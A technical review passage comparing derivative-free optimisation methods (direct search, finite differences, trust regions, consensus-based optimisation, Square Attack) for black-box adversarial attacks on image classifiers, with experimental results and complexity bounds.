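Royer reports only how the number of queries grows with the number of variables or the rank. The counts in the table assume that each direct search pairs every direction with its opposite and stores the current loss.

GFM is the central finite-difference method with a single random direction and a step size $\sigma_k$. Like DS-PD(1), it searches along one random line with at most two queries per iteration, but it then moves to a third point without checking the loss there. Testing GFM against DS-PD(1) therefore compares direct search with finite differences fairly directly.

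The step sizes still differ. GFM needs a suitable $\sigma_k$, but Royer does not report the values used or how they were chosen. A badly chosen $\sigma_k$ could make finite differences look worse than they are. Direct search depends less on its initial setting, because a starting step 1,000 times too long can be corrected with only ten halvings, which take 20 queries in one dimension.

The starting values of the factors $U$ and $V$ also matter. If both start at zero, changing only one leaves their product at zero. A deterministic search that changes one entry at a time would therefore not change the loss at any step size, whereas a random direction changes both factors at once. Savostianova and colleagues avoid the problem by starting one factor at random and the other at zero. They also found that the starting point noticeably affected the low-rank attack but not the ordinary one. At 30%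 of full rank, starting from a one-step gradient attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 2.5% from the random start. Royer does not say where the four black-box methods started.

### The experiment of March 2026

Each method attacked a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, taken from RobustBench, a public collection of networks and robustness tests. The test used 75 images, with up to 30,720 queries per image, and an attack counted as solved when it reached a target loss. The query budget allows about 15,000 iterations of DS-PD(1) or GFM at any rank, but only 26 complete rounds of the deterministic search at rank 3 and two at rank 32.

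Royer gives the results as data profiles, without a table of values. Judging by the scales of the plots, the best method solved roughly half of the images at rank 3 and roughly 40% at ranks 9, 16 and 32. In summary, Royer writes that deterministic direct search does well at small ranks and that the probabilistic versions handle increasing rank better. Royer does not mention GFM in the summary, and so claims no advantage there over finite differences.

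Two things may explain why the deterministic search did well at rank 3, even though one round can take 1,152 queries. First, if it polls opportunistically, it can move before finishing the round. When about half of the directions lead downhill and the step is short enough, it finds an acceptable move after about two queries. Second, changing one entry of a factor alters a whole row or column of pixels, which may suit images better than random changes to every entry. The experiment did not test either explanation.

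Raising the rank cannot remove any adversarial examples, because every rank-3 perturbation is also available at rank 32. The lower success at higher ranks therefore suggests that the extra variables made the search harder. This assumes that the target loss and the perturbation bound were the same at every rank, which Royer does not state. The difference between 50% and 40% is also only seven or eight images. The white-box attack, by contrast, became stronger as the rank rose to half of the maximum.

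Royer also does not give the target loss or say whether reaching it guarantees a misclassification. Royer defines the attack with a bound on either the $\ell_2$ norm or the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, but does not say which the test used. It is also unclear whether the network was adversarially trained, since RobustBench contains both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Without these details, the solved shares cannot be compared with the success rates of other attacks.

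The experiment also lacks a run of the same four methods directly on the pixels, which would show how much the low-rank form helps each method. The rank-32 test is a poor substitute because it has twice as many variables as a direct run would.

The slides call the results "fresh" and the numerical validation preliminary. The work is part of Bastien Cavarretta's doctoral thesis, and Royer lists him as a co-author of the related theory. As of June 2026, Royer's news page listed the Toulouse talk and a theoretical preprint from November 2025, but no later paper on low-rank black-box attacks.

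### Why random subspaces are not enough

For a smooth loss, deterministic direct search needs at most on the order of $n^2/\epsilon^2$ evaluations to reach a point where the gradient has length at most $\epsilon$. One factor of $n$ arises because each round tries about $2n$ directions, and the other because the best of them may capture only $1/\sqrt n$ of the gradient's length.

Roberts and Royer (2022) showed in *Direct search based on probabilistic descent in reduced spaces* that searching in random subspaces can reduce the factor $n^2$ to $n$. With $r$ orthogonal random directions and their opposites, the bound is of order $rn/\epsilon^2$. It equals the deterministic bound when $r=n$ and is smallest for a fixed, small $r$. The proof requires the subspace to capture enough of the gradient more than half of the time. Otherwise, the method could halve the step more often than it doubles it,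 and the step could shrink too early.

The remaining factor $n$ comes from the directions that each iteration leaves out, which contain most of the gradient. Each iteration takes little computation but makes little progress. Roberts and Royer found that random subspaces helped on standard test problems of moderately large dimension, but Royer warns in the Toulouse talk that these subspaces are not enough for adversarial attacks, because the dependence on $n$ remains.

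Restricting the perturbation to rank 3 reduces the number of variables $n$ from 3,072 to 576, which divides a bound proportional to $n$ by about 5 and one proportional to $n^2$ by about 28. This would favour the deterministic search most, which is consistent with its good result at that rank. The ratios are only a rough guide, because the loss also curves differently when the variables are factors instead of pixels.

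The restriction helps only if enough adversarial examples remain. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, offer measurements and a proof that enough remain. In white-box attacks on ImageNet networks, about 70% of the relative changes in the images' singular values were close to zero. The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the loss is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so with ten classes it lies in a space of at most ten dimensions.

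However, the proof concerns a different kind of rank and does not imply that a perturbation splits into thin factors, because each of those ten directions could be a full-rank matrix when arranged as an image. A black-box attacker also doesn't know the ten directions. Liu and colleagues learn a suitable subspace from a reference network and auxiliary data, and report that it makes several existing attacks more efficient. Royer's four methods use no such extra information.

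The low-rank form helps less on larger images, but it still helps. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a tenth of the full rank is about 22, and the factors then have 29,568 entries. That is about a fifth of the number of pixel values in the image, but nearly ten times the number in a whole CIFAR-10 image.

### Direct search on curved sets

An attacker can also enforce a restriction through the choice of moves. Riemannian direct search works on a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved set of permitted points. Examples include the sphere of all images at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from the original and the set of matrices with a fixed rank. The method chooses directions tangent to the set at the current point, takes a trial step and returns to the set using a formula called a retraction. It then applies the same sufficient-decrease rule and doubles or halves the step.

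On the sphere, tangent directions are perpendicular to the current perturbation, and the retraction rescales the result of each step to length $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=1$, a step of $(0,\,0.5)$ from the perturbation $(1,\,0)$ leads to $(1,\,0.5)$, which the retraction shortens to about $(0.894,\,0.447)$. Every image the attacker queries therefore satisfies the bound, although clipping to the valid pixel range could move the perturbation off the sphere.

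Cavarretta, Goyens and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity guarantees and polling strategies for Riemannian direct-search methods*, proved a bound on the number of evaluations and compared two ways of choosing directions. The attacker can project directions from the full space onto the tangent space or construct them inside the tangent space. On a sphere, direct construction gives a better bound, but for a CIFAR-10 image the improvement is only about 0.03%.

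The choice between direct construction and projection should matter more for low-rank matrices. The rank-3 perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image form a manifold of 549 dimensions, so direct construction needs 1,098 directions to search both ways along each dimension. Projecting all the pixel directions could produce 6,144. Royer (2026) reports in *Complexity guarantees and polling strategies for Riemannian direct-search methods*, a June talk on the paper, that direct construction did better in tests on small mathematical problems, especially when the full space had many more dimensions than the manifold. The Toulouse experiment searched over the factors instead of the manifold, so it did not test this method on images.

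Evidence on whether direct search beats finite differences on manifolds is mixed. *Retraction based Direct Search Methods for Derivative Free Riemannian Optimization* (2022) found that direct search with an added line search appeared to outperform a gradient-estimating method on smooth problems. *Riemannian optimization with finite-difference gradient approximations* reports better results for finite differences than for existing derivative-free methods. Its bound is proportional to the dimension of the manifold, whereas the bound for deterministic direct search grows with the square of the dimension. Royer's June talk lists a probabilistic Riemannian version for larger applications as the next step.

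## General-purpose methods against Square Attack

Coarse grids and low-rank factors add some knowledge of images to a general-purpose search, but Square Attack relies on such knowledge much more heavily. It repaints squares because convolutional networks are especially vulnerable to square-shaped changes, and starts from vertical stripes for a similar reason. A general-purpose optimiser that performed as well would spare testers from designing a new attack for every kind of input. Recent experiments suggest that general methods can come close on small images, but on ImageNet the closest one did so by using Square Attack's own moves.

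### Smoothing with a shrinking radius

Xu (2026), in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations*, introduces GS-PowerHP, a relative of natural evolution strategies (NES). Where NES averages the loss $F$ over a cloud of nearby images, GS-PowerHP averages $e^{-\gamma F}$, which gives most weight to the images with the lowest losses. At each step, the attacker draws ten Gaussian directions $u_i$, queries the images $x_k+hu_i$ and takes a step of length $\eta$:

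$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad v=\sum_{i=1}^{10}e^{-\gamma F(x_k+hu_i)}\,u_i .$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour low losses. If one sample's loss is 0.2 below another's, its weight is 1.1 times as large with the MNIST setting, $\gamma=0.5$, and 5 times as large with the ImageNet setting, $\gamma=8$.

In the targeted attacks, the distance $h$ shrinks by 0.1% at each step, so the search samples widely at first to find a promising region, then more closely to find a good point within it. On ImageNet, $h$ starts at 0.1, which puts each sample at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 39 from the current image. This is slightly more than the average length of the method's successful perturbations.

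Xu tested the shrinking cloud separately by comparing it with a fixed one, using the same settings for both on each image. Shrinking raised the success rate on ImageNet from 61% to 80%, a difference too large to attribute to chance with 100 images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both versions succeeded on nearly every image.

If all ten losses are equal, the formula makes $v$ the sum of ten random directions, and the attacker still takes a full step along it. Two-sided finite differences avoid this weakness because they would give a slope of zero.

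Xu also proves that the method approaches the global optimum if $\gamma$ is large enough. The proof does not cover the attack, because it assumes that the loss grows without limit far from the optimum, whereas the attack's loss is bounded. The attack also rescales its steps to a fixed length, and the proof applies only to steps that are not rescaled in this way.

### Certain success or a small change

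The main test used 100 images from each dataset. The target was always the class that the network considered least likely for the original image. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks used defensive distillation, and the ImageNet network was an ordinary ResNet-50. For the general methods, Xu set no perturbation bound and minimised

$$\max\Big\{\max_{k\ne t}p_k-p_t,\;-0.001\Big\}+\lambda\|d\|_2 ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Once the target leads by 0.001, only a shorter perturbation can lower this loss further.

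The table compares GS-PowerHP and Square with ZO-AdaMM, a random finite-difference method with momentum and adaptive steps. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, so the lengths are twice what they would be on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column counts ten queries per iteration for the two general methods and one for Square.

| Images | Method | Success rate | Average $\ell_2$ length | Iterations | Queries |
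|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GS-PowerHP | 100% | 4.68 | 1,247 | 12,470 |
| | ZO-AdaMM | 100% | 8.84 | 92 | 920 |
| | Square | 100% | 9.76 | 887 | 887 |
| CIFAR-10 | GS-PowerHP | 100% | 1.67 | 597 | 5,970 |
| | ZO-AdaMM | 100% | 12.80 | 71 | 710 |
| | Square | 100% | 9.85 | 471 | 471 |
| ImageNet | GS-PowerHP | 78% | 35.8 | 1,389 | 13,890 |
| | ZO-AdaMM | 61% | 104.9 | 2,896 | 28,960 |
| | Square | 100% | 49.94 | 2,209 | 2,209 |

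The query counts for the general methods include all queries up to the smallest successful perturbation. The first success may have come much earlier, so these counts are roughly upper limits on the number of queries it needed. Checking each new image as well as the ten samples would add another 10%. However, an attacker who wants the smallest perturbation cannot know it has been found until the query budget runs out, after 25,000 queries on the small images or 30,000 on ImageNet. Xu says that Square used a different loss and stopping rule but does not describe them.

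GS-PowerHP's main advantage is that its perturbations are smaller. On CIFAR-10, it typically changed a pixel value by about 1.5% of the full range, compared with 8.9% for Square. On ImageNet the gap was narrower, at 4.6% and 6.4%, and GS-PowerHP failed on 22 images.

The penalty $\lambda\|d\|_2$ helps explain this trade. An unaltered image has a loss of at most 1, so a successful perturbation of length 35.8 can lower the loss only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.028. A very small $\lambda$, however, would do little to shorten a perturbation that already works. Square has no such penalty and gains nothing by staying well inside its bound, which fits the almost identical lengths of its perturbations within each dataset.

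Square's larger perturbations also reflect the bounds that Xu tried. On CIFAR-10, these were 1, 10, 15, 20 and 40, while 1.67 was enough for GS-PowerHP, so the test does not show whether Square would succeed with a bound of 2 or 3. On ImageNet, the listed bound of 250 does not match the reported length of 49.94, so Square's actual setting is unclear.

ZO-AdaMM gives the better comparison on small images, because its perturbations were about as large as Square's. On MNIST, it needed about as many queries as Square or fewer, and it changed the image slightly less. On CIFAR-10, it used 710 queries to Square's 471, and its perturbations were 30% larger. A general method can be competitive when the image is small and the permitted change is large. On ImageNet, ZO-AdaMM failed on 39 images, and its perturbations were twice as large as Square's.

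The general-purpose methods also show a trade-off between success rate and perturbation size. ZO-SGD, which uses plain random finite differences, succeeded on 80% of the ImageNet images, slightly more than GS-PowerHP, but its perturbations were five times as large. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns how the variables vary together, found the smallest perturbations on MNIST, but Xu could not run it on ImageNet because it would have needed 165 GB of memory.

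### Steering by consensus

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested consensus-based optimisation (CBO), which keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations. At each step, CBO computes their weighted average, again with weights $e^{-\gamma F}$, and moves every candidate towards that average. It then adds random noise, which is larger for candidates far from the average. CBO evaluates only ten of the 50 candidates per step to save queries.

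A simplified version, consensus hopping, moves all the candidates onto the average $c$ and draws new ones around it. The next average is

$$c_{k+1}=c_k+h\,\frac{\sum_i e^{-\gamma F(c_k+hu_i)}\,u_i}{\sum_i e^{-\gamma F(c_k+hu_i)}} .$$

The numerator is the vector $v$ from GS-PowerHP. With the same samples and the same $\gamma$, the two methods move in the same direction and differ only in step length.

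Consensus hopping is also close to a finite-difference method. For a smooth loss and a small $h$,

$$e^{-\gamma F(c+hu)}\approx e^{-\gamma F(c)}\big(1-\gamma h\,\nabla F(c)\cdot u\big).$$

Multiplying by $u$ and averaging over many Gaussian directions leaves $-\gamma h\nabla F(c)$, apart from a factor that cancels in the fraction. The step is therefore about $-\gamma h^2\nabla F(c)$, an ordinary gradient step. Roith and colleagues prove this for infinitely many samples, and their results with finite samples are consistent with the theory. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, consensus hopping averaged 1,833 queries and NES averaged 1,823.

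The full population method did much better in the same test, averaging 494 queries. All three methods succeeded on every image within an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.05. Since exponential weights made almost no difference on their own, CBO's lead probably comes from its population. The candidates spread over a wide area, whereas NES samples very close to one image. CBO also used fewer queries per step.

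CBO's advantage was less consistent in harder attacks. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Roith and colleagues searched over a coarse grid with a budget of 100,000 queries. On Inception-v3, CBO failed on 3.5% of images and averaged 14,478 queries over its successes, while NES failed on 1.7% and averaged 10,164. They conclude that CBO is not competitive in this setting, but its median query count was lower than NES's on the other two networks, at 3,730 against 5,305 on ResNet-50 and 2,239 against 4,234 on VGG-16. CBO often needed fewer queries than NES but sometimes needed very many on a hard image.

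### Borrowing Square's moves

Roith and colleagues also tried to give CBO the structure that Square exploits. The table shows untargeted attacks on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell lists results for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, in that order. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Method | What the search changes | Failures | Average queries |
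|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Coarse grid | 1.6%, 0.2%, 0.1% | 1,388, 1,044, 729 |
| CBO | Coarse grid | 1.5%, 0.1%, 0.01% | 417, 250, 140 |
| NES | Positions and sizes of 50 squares | 29.6%, 17.2%, 14.9% | 3,267, 2,700, 2,035 |
| CBO | Positions and sizes of 50 squares | 20.9%, 9.5%, 4.5% | 380, 293, 182 |
| CBO | Whole image, with random squares as noise | 1.2%, 0%, 0% | 227, 96, 40 |
| Square | Whole image, with random squares | 0.3%, 0%, 0% | 197, 73, 31 |

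The first attempt represented the perturbation as 50 squares with adjustable positions and sizes, which made both methods fail more often. The random signs that set each square's colour stayed fixed, so the search could only move and resize the squares. NES also changed each position by only about 0.001 of the image width, which is less than a quarter of a pixel on a 224-pixel image. Most edges would not move at all and the others would jump by a whole pixel, which would make slope estimates unreliable.

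CBO worked much better in the second attempt, which again searched over the whole image but added random squares to the candidates instead of Gaussian noise. Its average query count was within 15% of Square Attack's on Inception-v3 and within about 30% on the other two networks. If each failed attack is counted as using the full query budget, the gap on Inception-v3 widens to 344 queries for CBO against about 226 for Square Attack.

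Changing the noise reduced CBO's average by 46% to 71% compared with the coarse grid. This is strong evidence that the form of the moves matters, although the stripes may account for part of the improvement. In the first attempt, NES had a median of one query on VGG-16, so the starting pattern alone must have fooled the network on over 40% of the images.

The attack needed more queries when Roith and colleagues switched off the consensus step, which pulls the candidates towards their average, and let each candidate search alone. But averaging also blurs the squares and leaves some pixels short of the full permitted change. Square avoids this by keeping a single candidate. Square's figures come from its original paper rather than a new run, so small differences between it and CBO mean little.

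A test with wave patterns supports the same conclusion. SimBA, an attack published in 2019, takes a fixed step along one cosine pattern and tries the opposite step if the first does not help. This is close to three-point search with directions chosen for images. On Inception-v3, CBO succeeded on 19.6% of images when it adjusted all the low-frequency patterns at once and on 59.1% when it changed one at a time. NES reached 68.7%, and SimBA reached 86.9% when Roith and colleagues ran its public code. However, SimBA's perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 4.6 and NES had to stay within 3, so the larger changes may explain part of SimBA's lead.

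### Changing the objective instead of the optimiser

An attacker can also improve a search without changing how it proposes steps. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) runs an untargeted attack for a few iterations, then picks the wrong class with the highest probability and tries to raise that probability further. This addresses a weakness of untargeted losses that only measure the probability of the correct class.

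Suppose a network gives an image probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.20 for ship, and the attacker can choose between two changes:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 | cat |
| Change B | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.13 | dog |

An attacker who used cross-entropy would pick A, because A lowers the probability of the correct class further, but only B makes the network misclassify the input. An attacker who used the margin loss, or who had already chosen dog as the target, would pick B.

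The main experiment attacked five undefended ImageNet networks on 100 images each, with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255. SimBA and Square had 10,000 iterations, and Square used cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss. Choosing a target raised SimBA's success rate from 67% to 75% and Square's from 96% to 99%. The gains were largest on ResNet-50, where SimBA rose from 43% to 70% and Square from 81% to 94%. Switching to the target at any point between 5 and 500 iterations gave similar results.

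These rates were close to the best expected from this kind of targeting. In a separate test, the attacker knew in advance which class an untargeted run would eventually reach, and targeted it. SimBA then succeeded on 76% of images and Square on 99%.

The success rate of the bandit attack, which uses finite differences, went from 37% to 34%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Opportunistic Target Selection* attributes the lack of improvement to the gradient estimate, which may already give the search a consistent direction.

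Square also gained nothing when it used the margin loss. On ResNet-50, with 15,000 iterations, Square succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy. Choosing a target brought the cross-entropy version up to 98.0%. (A rate of 98.7% is impossible with 100 runs, so the margin result must come from a different number of runs.)

The paper argues that its method is still useful because the margin loss needs the network's raw scores. That is only partly true, because an attacker who sees all the probabilities can use the margin loss too.

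### Defended networks

Adversarial training makes query attacks much less successful, and choosing a target does not restore their success. *Opportunistic Target Selection* also tested attacks on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using 50 images. SimBA succeeded on 22–28% of images and Square on 56–70%, with no significant difference between the untargeted and targeted versions. On the defended ResNet-50, attacks on most images either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed after using the whole budget, so a more efficient search could have changed the outcome for only a few images.

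Xu reports a 100% success rate for both GS-PowerHP and Square in untargeted attacks on the same defended ResNet-18. The two results do not conflict, because Xu's attacks could make larger changes. GS-PowerHP's perturbations averaged 25.8 in length and Square's 27.2, while moving every pixel value by 8/255 gives a length of only 24.3 on the same scale. The defence may still work well within the tighter 8/255 bound.

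Under a loose bound, the choice of general method mattered more than on small undefended networks. GS-PowerHP's fixed-radius predecessor succeeded on 82% of images, ZO-AdaMM on 97% and ZO-SGD on 53%, all with 10,000 queries. Xu gives no query count for Square in this test, so we cannot tell which of the two successful attacks used fewer queries.

A general method came closest to Square on a small defended network with a large query budget. Roith and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.3 and up to a million queries per image. CBO, working directly on the pixels, reduced the network's accuracy to 88.53%. Square, with the same maximum budget, reduced it to 88.25%, a difference of 28 of the 10,000 test images. Projected gradient descent, which uses the gradient, reduced it to 89.62%. Few attackers could make a million queries to a paid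 service, but a tester with a local copy of the network could.

### Comparing optimisers under one loss

Using the same loss for every optimiser removes an obvious difference between them, but it can still favour some over others. On ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 43% of images when the objective used only the probability of the correct class, and on 70% when a target was chosen early. A rival attack that succeeded on 60% of the same images under either objective would rank above SimBA in a study that used the first objective for both attacks, and below it in a study that used the second for both.

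Xu's loss may have held back the general methods in a similar way. It uses raw probabilities, and a confident network gives the least likely class a probability near zero. Raising that probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001 lowers Xu's loss by only about 0.0001, but lowers cross-entropy by 4.6. Early progress in a targeted attack therefore barely changes Xu's loss.

The targeted attacks of Roith and colleagues suggest how much the rest of the setup can matter. With cross-entropy loss and a coarse grid, NES succeeded on 99.2% of images against an ImageNet ResNet-50, using 5,931 queries on average. Its $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.05 limits the perturbation's length to 38.8 on Xu's scale, close to GS-PowerHP's average of 35.8. GS-PowerHP succeeded on only 78% of images, although its exponential weights produce nearly the same kind of step as NES. The budgets, the sample sizes and probably the target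 classes also differed, so the loss cannot explain the whole gap. But a reader who saw only Xu's results could easily conclude that finite-difference methods are poor at targeted attacks on large images.

A better design would run each optimiser with at least two losses and judge every run by the same bound and the same test of success. *Opportunistic Target Selection* comes close by testing three attacks with and without a target. It found that adding a target helps SimBA and cross-entropy Square but not the bandit attack, which it could not have found with only one of those objectives.

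## The three methods on a common footing

No published study appears to have compared random finite differences, stochastic three-point search (STP) and a random-subspace trust-region method on the same attack. Boucherouite and colleagues tested STP against finite differences on ten MNIST images, and Royer tested other direct searches against finite differences on low-rank perturbations. Ughi and colleagues came closest, comparing five attacks that included a random finite-difference method (Frank-Wolfe), a randomised direct search (Square Attack) and a trust-region method (BOBYQA). But Square Attack uses moves designed for images, BOBYQA works on chosen pixels or blocks instead of random subspaces, and they did not test STP.

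These experiments used different networks, losses and perturbation bounds, so combining their results would not give a reliable ranking. A calculation can put the methods on equal terms by giving each one the same image and smooth loss, along with its own best step size, and then finding its average decrease in loss per query.

### Progress per query

Write $g$ for the gradient at the current image and, as before, let $M$ be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. For any move $v$,

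$$F(x+v)\le F(x)+g\cdot v+\tfrac M2\|v\|^2 .$$

Assume also that the scores are exact, the attacker stores the current loss and no bound limits the perturbation. Along a random unit direction $u$, the squared slope $(g\cdot u)^2$ averages $\|g\|^2/n$, and for large $n$ the size of the slope averages $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}\,\|g\|$.

STP fixes its step $\alpha$ before it knows the slope. The guaranteed decrease averages

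$$\alpha\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi n}}\,\|g\|-\tfrac M2\alpha^2 ,$$

which is largest when $\alpha=\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}\,\|g\|/M$. The decrease is then $\|g\|^2/(\pi nM)$. Each step takes two queries, so in units of $\|g\|^2/M$ the decrease per query is about $0.16/n$.

A finite-difference attacker with one direction first measures the slope, then moves a distance $|g\cdot u|/M$ downhill. The guaranteed decrease is $(g\cdot u)^2/(2M)$, which averages $\|g\|^2/(2nM)$. A forward step also takes two queries, which gives $0.25/n$ per query. The improvement over STP comes entirely from making the step length proportional to the slope.

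With $p$ orthogonal directions, the decrease averages $p\|g\|^2/(2nM)$ and the step takes $p+1$ queries. In units of $\|g\|^2/M$, the decrease per query is therefore $p/(2(p+1)n)$, or $0.45/n$ for ten directions. Extra directions help because they all share the one query at the current image, but using all $n$ raises the figure only to $0.5/n$. Central differences take two separate queries for each direction, so they stay at $0.25/n$ for any number of directions.

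A linear trust-region model in the same ten directions uses the same ten slopes. If its radius equals the ideal step length, it proposes the same move as the finite-difference attacker. An iteration also takes eleven queries, so when the method accepts the trial step, it achieves the same $0.45/n$.

The last two columns below are for a CIFAR-10 image with $n=3{,}072$, taking $\|g\|=M=1$ for illustration and assuming that the gradient keeps its length.

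| Method | Queries per step | Decrease per query | Decrease per query, CIFAR-10 | Queries to lower the loss by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 2 | $0.16/n$ | 0.000052 | 1,930 |
| Finite differences, one direction | 2 | $0.25/n$ | 0.000081 | 1,229 |
| Finite differences, ten orthogonal directions | 11 | $0.45/n$ | 0.00015 | 676 |
| Linear trust region, ten directions, step accepted | 11 | $0.45/n$ | 0.00015 | 676 |

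For a 224 by 224 colour image, every count in the last column would be 49 times as large.

The figure for STP is slightly too low, because it counts steps that would raise the loss, which STP rejects. If the loss has curvature $M$ in every direction, accounting for these rejections raises the figure to about $0.20/n$ and makes the best step about 1.5 times as long. An attacker who tries one side first, and skips the other if the loss has already fallen, would reach about $0.24/n$, almost the same as finite differences along one direction.

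Orthogonality contributes very little to the result for ten directions. On a CIFAR-10 image, ten independent directions with the best step scaling would give a figure only 0.3% lower. Rando and colleagues also note that, in existing theory, orthogonal directions do not change the dominant terms of the convergence rate.

The largest gap in the table is a factor of 2.9, and restricting the search well can make a larger difference than that. If the attacker searches only $k$ variables, such as the blocks of a coarse grid, and these capture a share $s$ of the gradient's squared length, every figure in the table is multiplied by $sn/k$. An 8 by 8 grid in three colour channels has 192 variables. If it captured 30% of the squared length, each method would make 4.8 times as much progress per query. The 30% is an invented figure, but the formula helps explain why blocks could matter more than the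 choice of optimiser in the experiments on images.

### What the calculation leaves out

The attacker does not know $M$, and so may misjudge the step length. A step $a$ times the ideal length guarantees $a(2-a)$ times the ideal decrease, so halving the ideal step keeps 75% of the guaranteed decrease and doubling it keeps none. A finite-difference attacker needs to estimate only $M$, because the attacker measures the slope directly. STP with a fixed step needs an estimate of $\|g\|/M$, which changes as the gradient shrinks. Davar and Grapiglia ask the user of their trust-region method to supply an estimate of $M$. If that estimate is half the true value, the method guarantees only that the gradient will be at most twice as long as requested.

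A trust-region method can find a suitable radius by trial and error, but failed trials use up queries. Suppose the loss curves by $M$ in every direction and the method has just accepted a step of the ideal length. It then doubles the radius, fails because the next trial step is twice the ideal length, halves the radius and succeeds. If the attacker keeps the model after the failure, each success takes 12 queries instead of 11, and the decrease per query falls only to $0.42/n$. If the attacker draws a new subspace after every failure, each success takes 22 queries and the decrease per query falls to $0.23/n$, slightly worse than finite differences along one direction.

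The best radius also depends on how much of the gradient each subspace contains, which is why Chen and Xie object to the usual update. For subspaces drawn uniformly at random, this dependence matters less as the number of directions grows. Using one well-chosen radius for every subspace loses 36% of the ideal decrease with one direction, 21% with two and 5% with ten.

Curvature along a random direction may be far below $M$, the largest curvature in any direction. If it were $M/50$ along the directions the attacker draws, the best step would be 50 times as long as one based on $M$ and would lower the loss 50 times as much. A trust-region method or a direct search that doubles its step can find this longer step, but STP with a fixed step based on $M$ and finite differences without a line search cannot. The ability to lengthen a step could therefore matter more than any of the constants in the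 table. However, no finite $M$ bounds the curvature at the kinks in a piecewise-linear network.

The table does not show one effect of noise on STP, which has to measure the change in loss over the same distance that it moves. With $\|g\|=M=1$, its ideal step on a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.014, which typically changes the loss by 0.0002. An attacker who sees losses rounded to three decimals would usually miss a change that small. A step of 0.1 would produce a change that is easier to detect, but it is far too long for this curvature. Finite differences avoid this problem because they can measure the slope over one distance and move by another.

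Random subspaces make noise harder to handle in theory, too. *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees* (2026) points out that a trust-region method in random subspaces does not automatically keep its radius above a minimum. The analysis needs such a minimum when losses are noisy, because the real decrease from a very short step can be smaller than the measurement error. The paper modifies the algorithm to deal with this.

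The perturbation bound changes the problem more fundamentally. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, finite-difference attacks usually take sign steps, which the calculation does not cover. Many pixels also reach their limits late in an attack, so part of each proposed move has no effect.

Reusing old points can help or hurt. Suppose a trust-region method keeps five of its ten directions, which reduces an iteration to six queries. If the slopes along the old directions have not changed, all ten directions contribute and the figure rises to $0.83/n$. But on a loss that has curvature $M$ in every direction, the last step has reduced those slopes to zero, so only the new directions contribute and the figure falls to $0.42/n$.

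### Worst-case bounds

The same reasoning gives a limit on the number of queries needed to make the gradient small. While the gradient is longer than $\epsilon$, each query lowers the loss by at least $c\,\epsilon^2/(nM)$ on average, where $c$ is 0.16, 0.25 or 0.45. The total decrease cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss $F_0$ and the lowest possible loss $F_{\min}$, so the expected number of queries is at most about

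$$\frac{nM\,(F_0-F_{\min})}{c\,\epsilon^2}.$$

This gives the bound of order $n/\epsilon^2$ for randomised methods. Published proofs are more involved because they cannot assume ideal step sizes.

For deterministic direct search, the same reasoning gives a larger bound, of order $n^2/\epsilon^2$. If the gradient has equal components, a full round of $2n$ queries guarantees a decrease of only $\|g\|^2/(2nM)$, or $0.25/n^2$ per query in the units used above. Cartis and Roberts (2026), in *A note on the complexity of random subspace model-based methods*, cite earlier work showing that no deterministic direct search can improve on this $n^2$ dependence.

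| Method | Order of evaluations | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic direct search | $n^2/\epsilon^2$ | Every run |
| STP | $n/\epsilon^2$ | The average over runs |
| Random finite differences, one direction | $n/\epsilon^2$ | The average over runs |
| Probabilistic direct search, one direction both ways | $n/\epsilon^2$ | A run, with high probability |
| Linear trust region in $p$ random directions | $pn/\epsilon^2$ | The average, or a run with high probability |
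| TRFD-S, a trust region using all $n$ slopes | $n/\epsilon^2$ | Every run |

All of these bounds assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate and that the loss has a lower limit. Most also assume exact evaluations and no constraints, though the TRFD-S bound of Davar and Grapiglia allows convex constraints, such as a limit on the perturbation's size. For the easier case of a convex loss, El Bakkali El Kadi and Saadi report that STP and random finite differences both need on the order of $n/\epsilon$ evaluations to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Both need on the order of $n\log(1/\epsilon)$ if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate everywhere.

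TRFD-S shows that a method does not need randomness to avoid the factor $n^2$. It measures every slope and combines them into one step, whereas deterministic direct search uses its $2n$ queries to choose a single coordinate. However, the bound also depends on the sampling distance, which is how far the samples lie from the current point. In *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods*, Chaudhry and Scheinberg (2025) analyse a full-space trust-region method that estimates slopes by forward differences. Their bound is of order $n^2/\epsilon^2$ when the sampling distance equals the trust-region radius. Dividing that distance by $\sqrt n$ makes the slopes accurate enough to reduce the bound to $n/\epsilon^2$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this means sampling at about 1/55 of the radius.

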